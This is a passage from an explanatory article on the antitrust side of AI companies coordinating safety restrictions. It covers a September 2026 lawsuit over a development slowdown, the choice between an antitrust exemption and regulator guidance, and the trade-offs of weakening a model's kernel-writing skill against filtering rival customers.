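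Companies can also adopt similar policies without meeting, after their leaders publicly support the same idea. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will need evidence of an agreement, because American courts don't treat similar behaviour alone as sufficient proof. Public statements may be part of that evidence, but executives also make them to persuade lawmakers.

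The lawsuit is about the pace of development, not who may use a model. A joint restriction on access could be easier to challenge, because the companies it shut out could point to specific requests and lost work.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published experts' answers on the subject in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

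An exemption would allow companies to do things that are now illegal, while guidance would explain what they can already legally do. In 2014, American regulators stated in such guidance that companies could normally share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. For AI, regulators might similarly approve of companies telling each other about ways around a model's safeguards but warn them against agreeing on which customers to refuse.

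A restriction delays rivals much more if every strong developer adopts it, but agreeing to adopt it together carries the greatest legal risk for AI companies. A law requiring the restriction would remove most of that risk. Competitors may legally ask Congress for such a law together, even if it would benefit them.

### Who pays when the model itself is weaker?

Skill suppression affects every user who needs the skill. Suppose 10,000 customers want excellent kernels and 100 of them are restricted rivals. A filter that catches 90% of the rivals and wrongly blocks 1% of the other customers denies help to 90 rivals and 99 innocent customers. Suppression denies it to all 100 rivals and all 9,900 innocent customers. It therefore stops ten more rivals than the filter does, but also denies help to 9,801 more innocent customers.

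A customer who gets a weakened model may lose less than one whom a filter blocks, since even the weakened Fable 5.2 probably writes better kernels than Opus 5, the fallback for Opus 5.5. Weakening the model also spares customers from false accusations and from having to show their research plans to a possible competitor. A small laboratory without lawyers or security certificates gets the same model as a large company.

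If Anthropic weakens the model, a safety researcher can't apply for access to the missing skill unless Anthropic also maintains a stronger version for vetted customers. Customers who make up for the weaker model with extra attempts have to pay for them. A well-funded rival can afford that, but a doctoral student with a fixed budget may have to accept a slower kernel.
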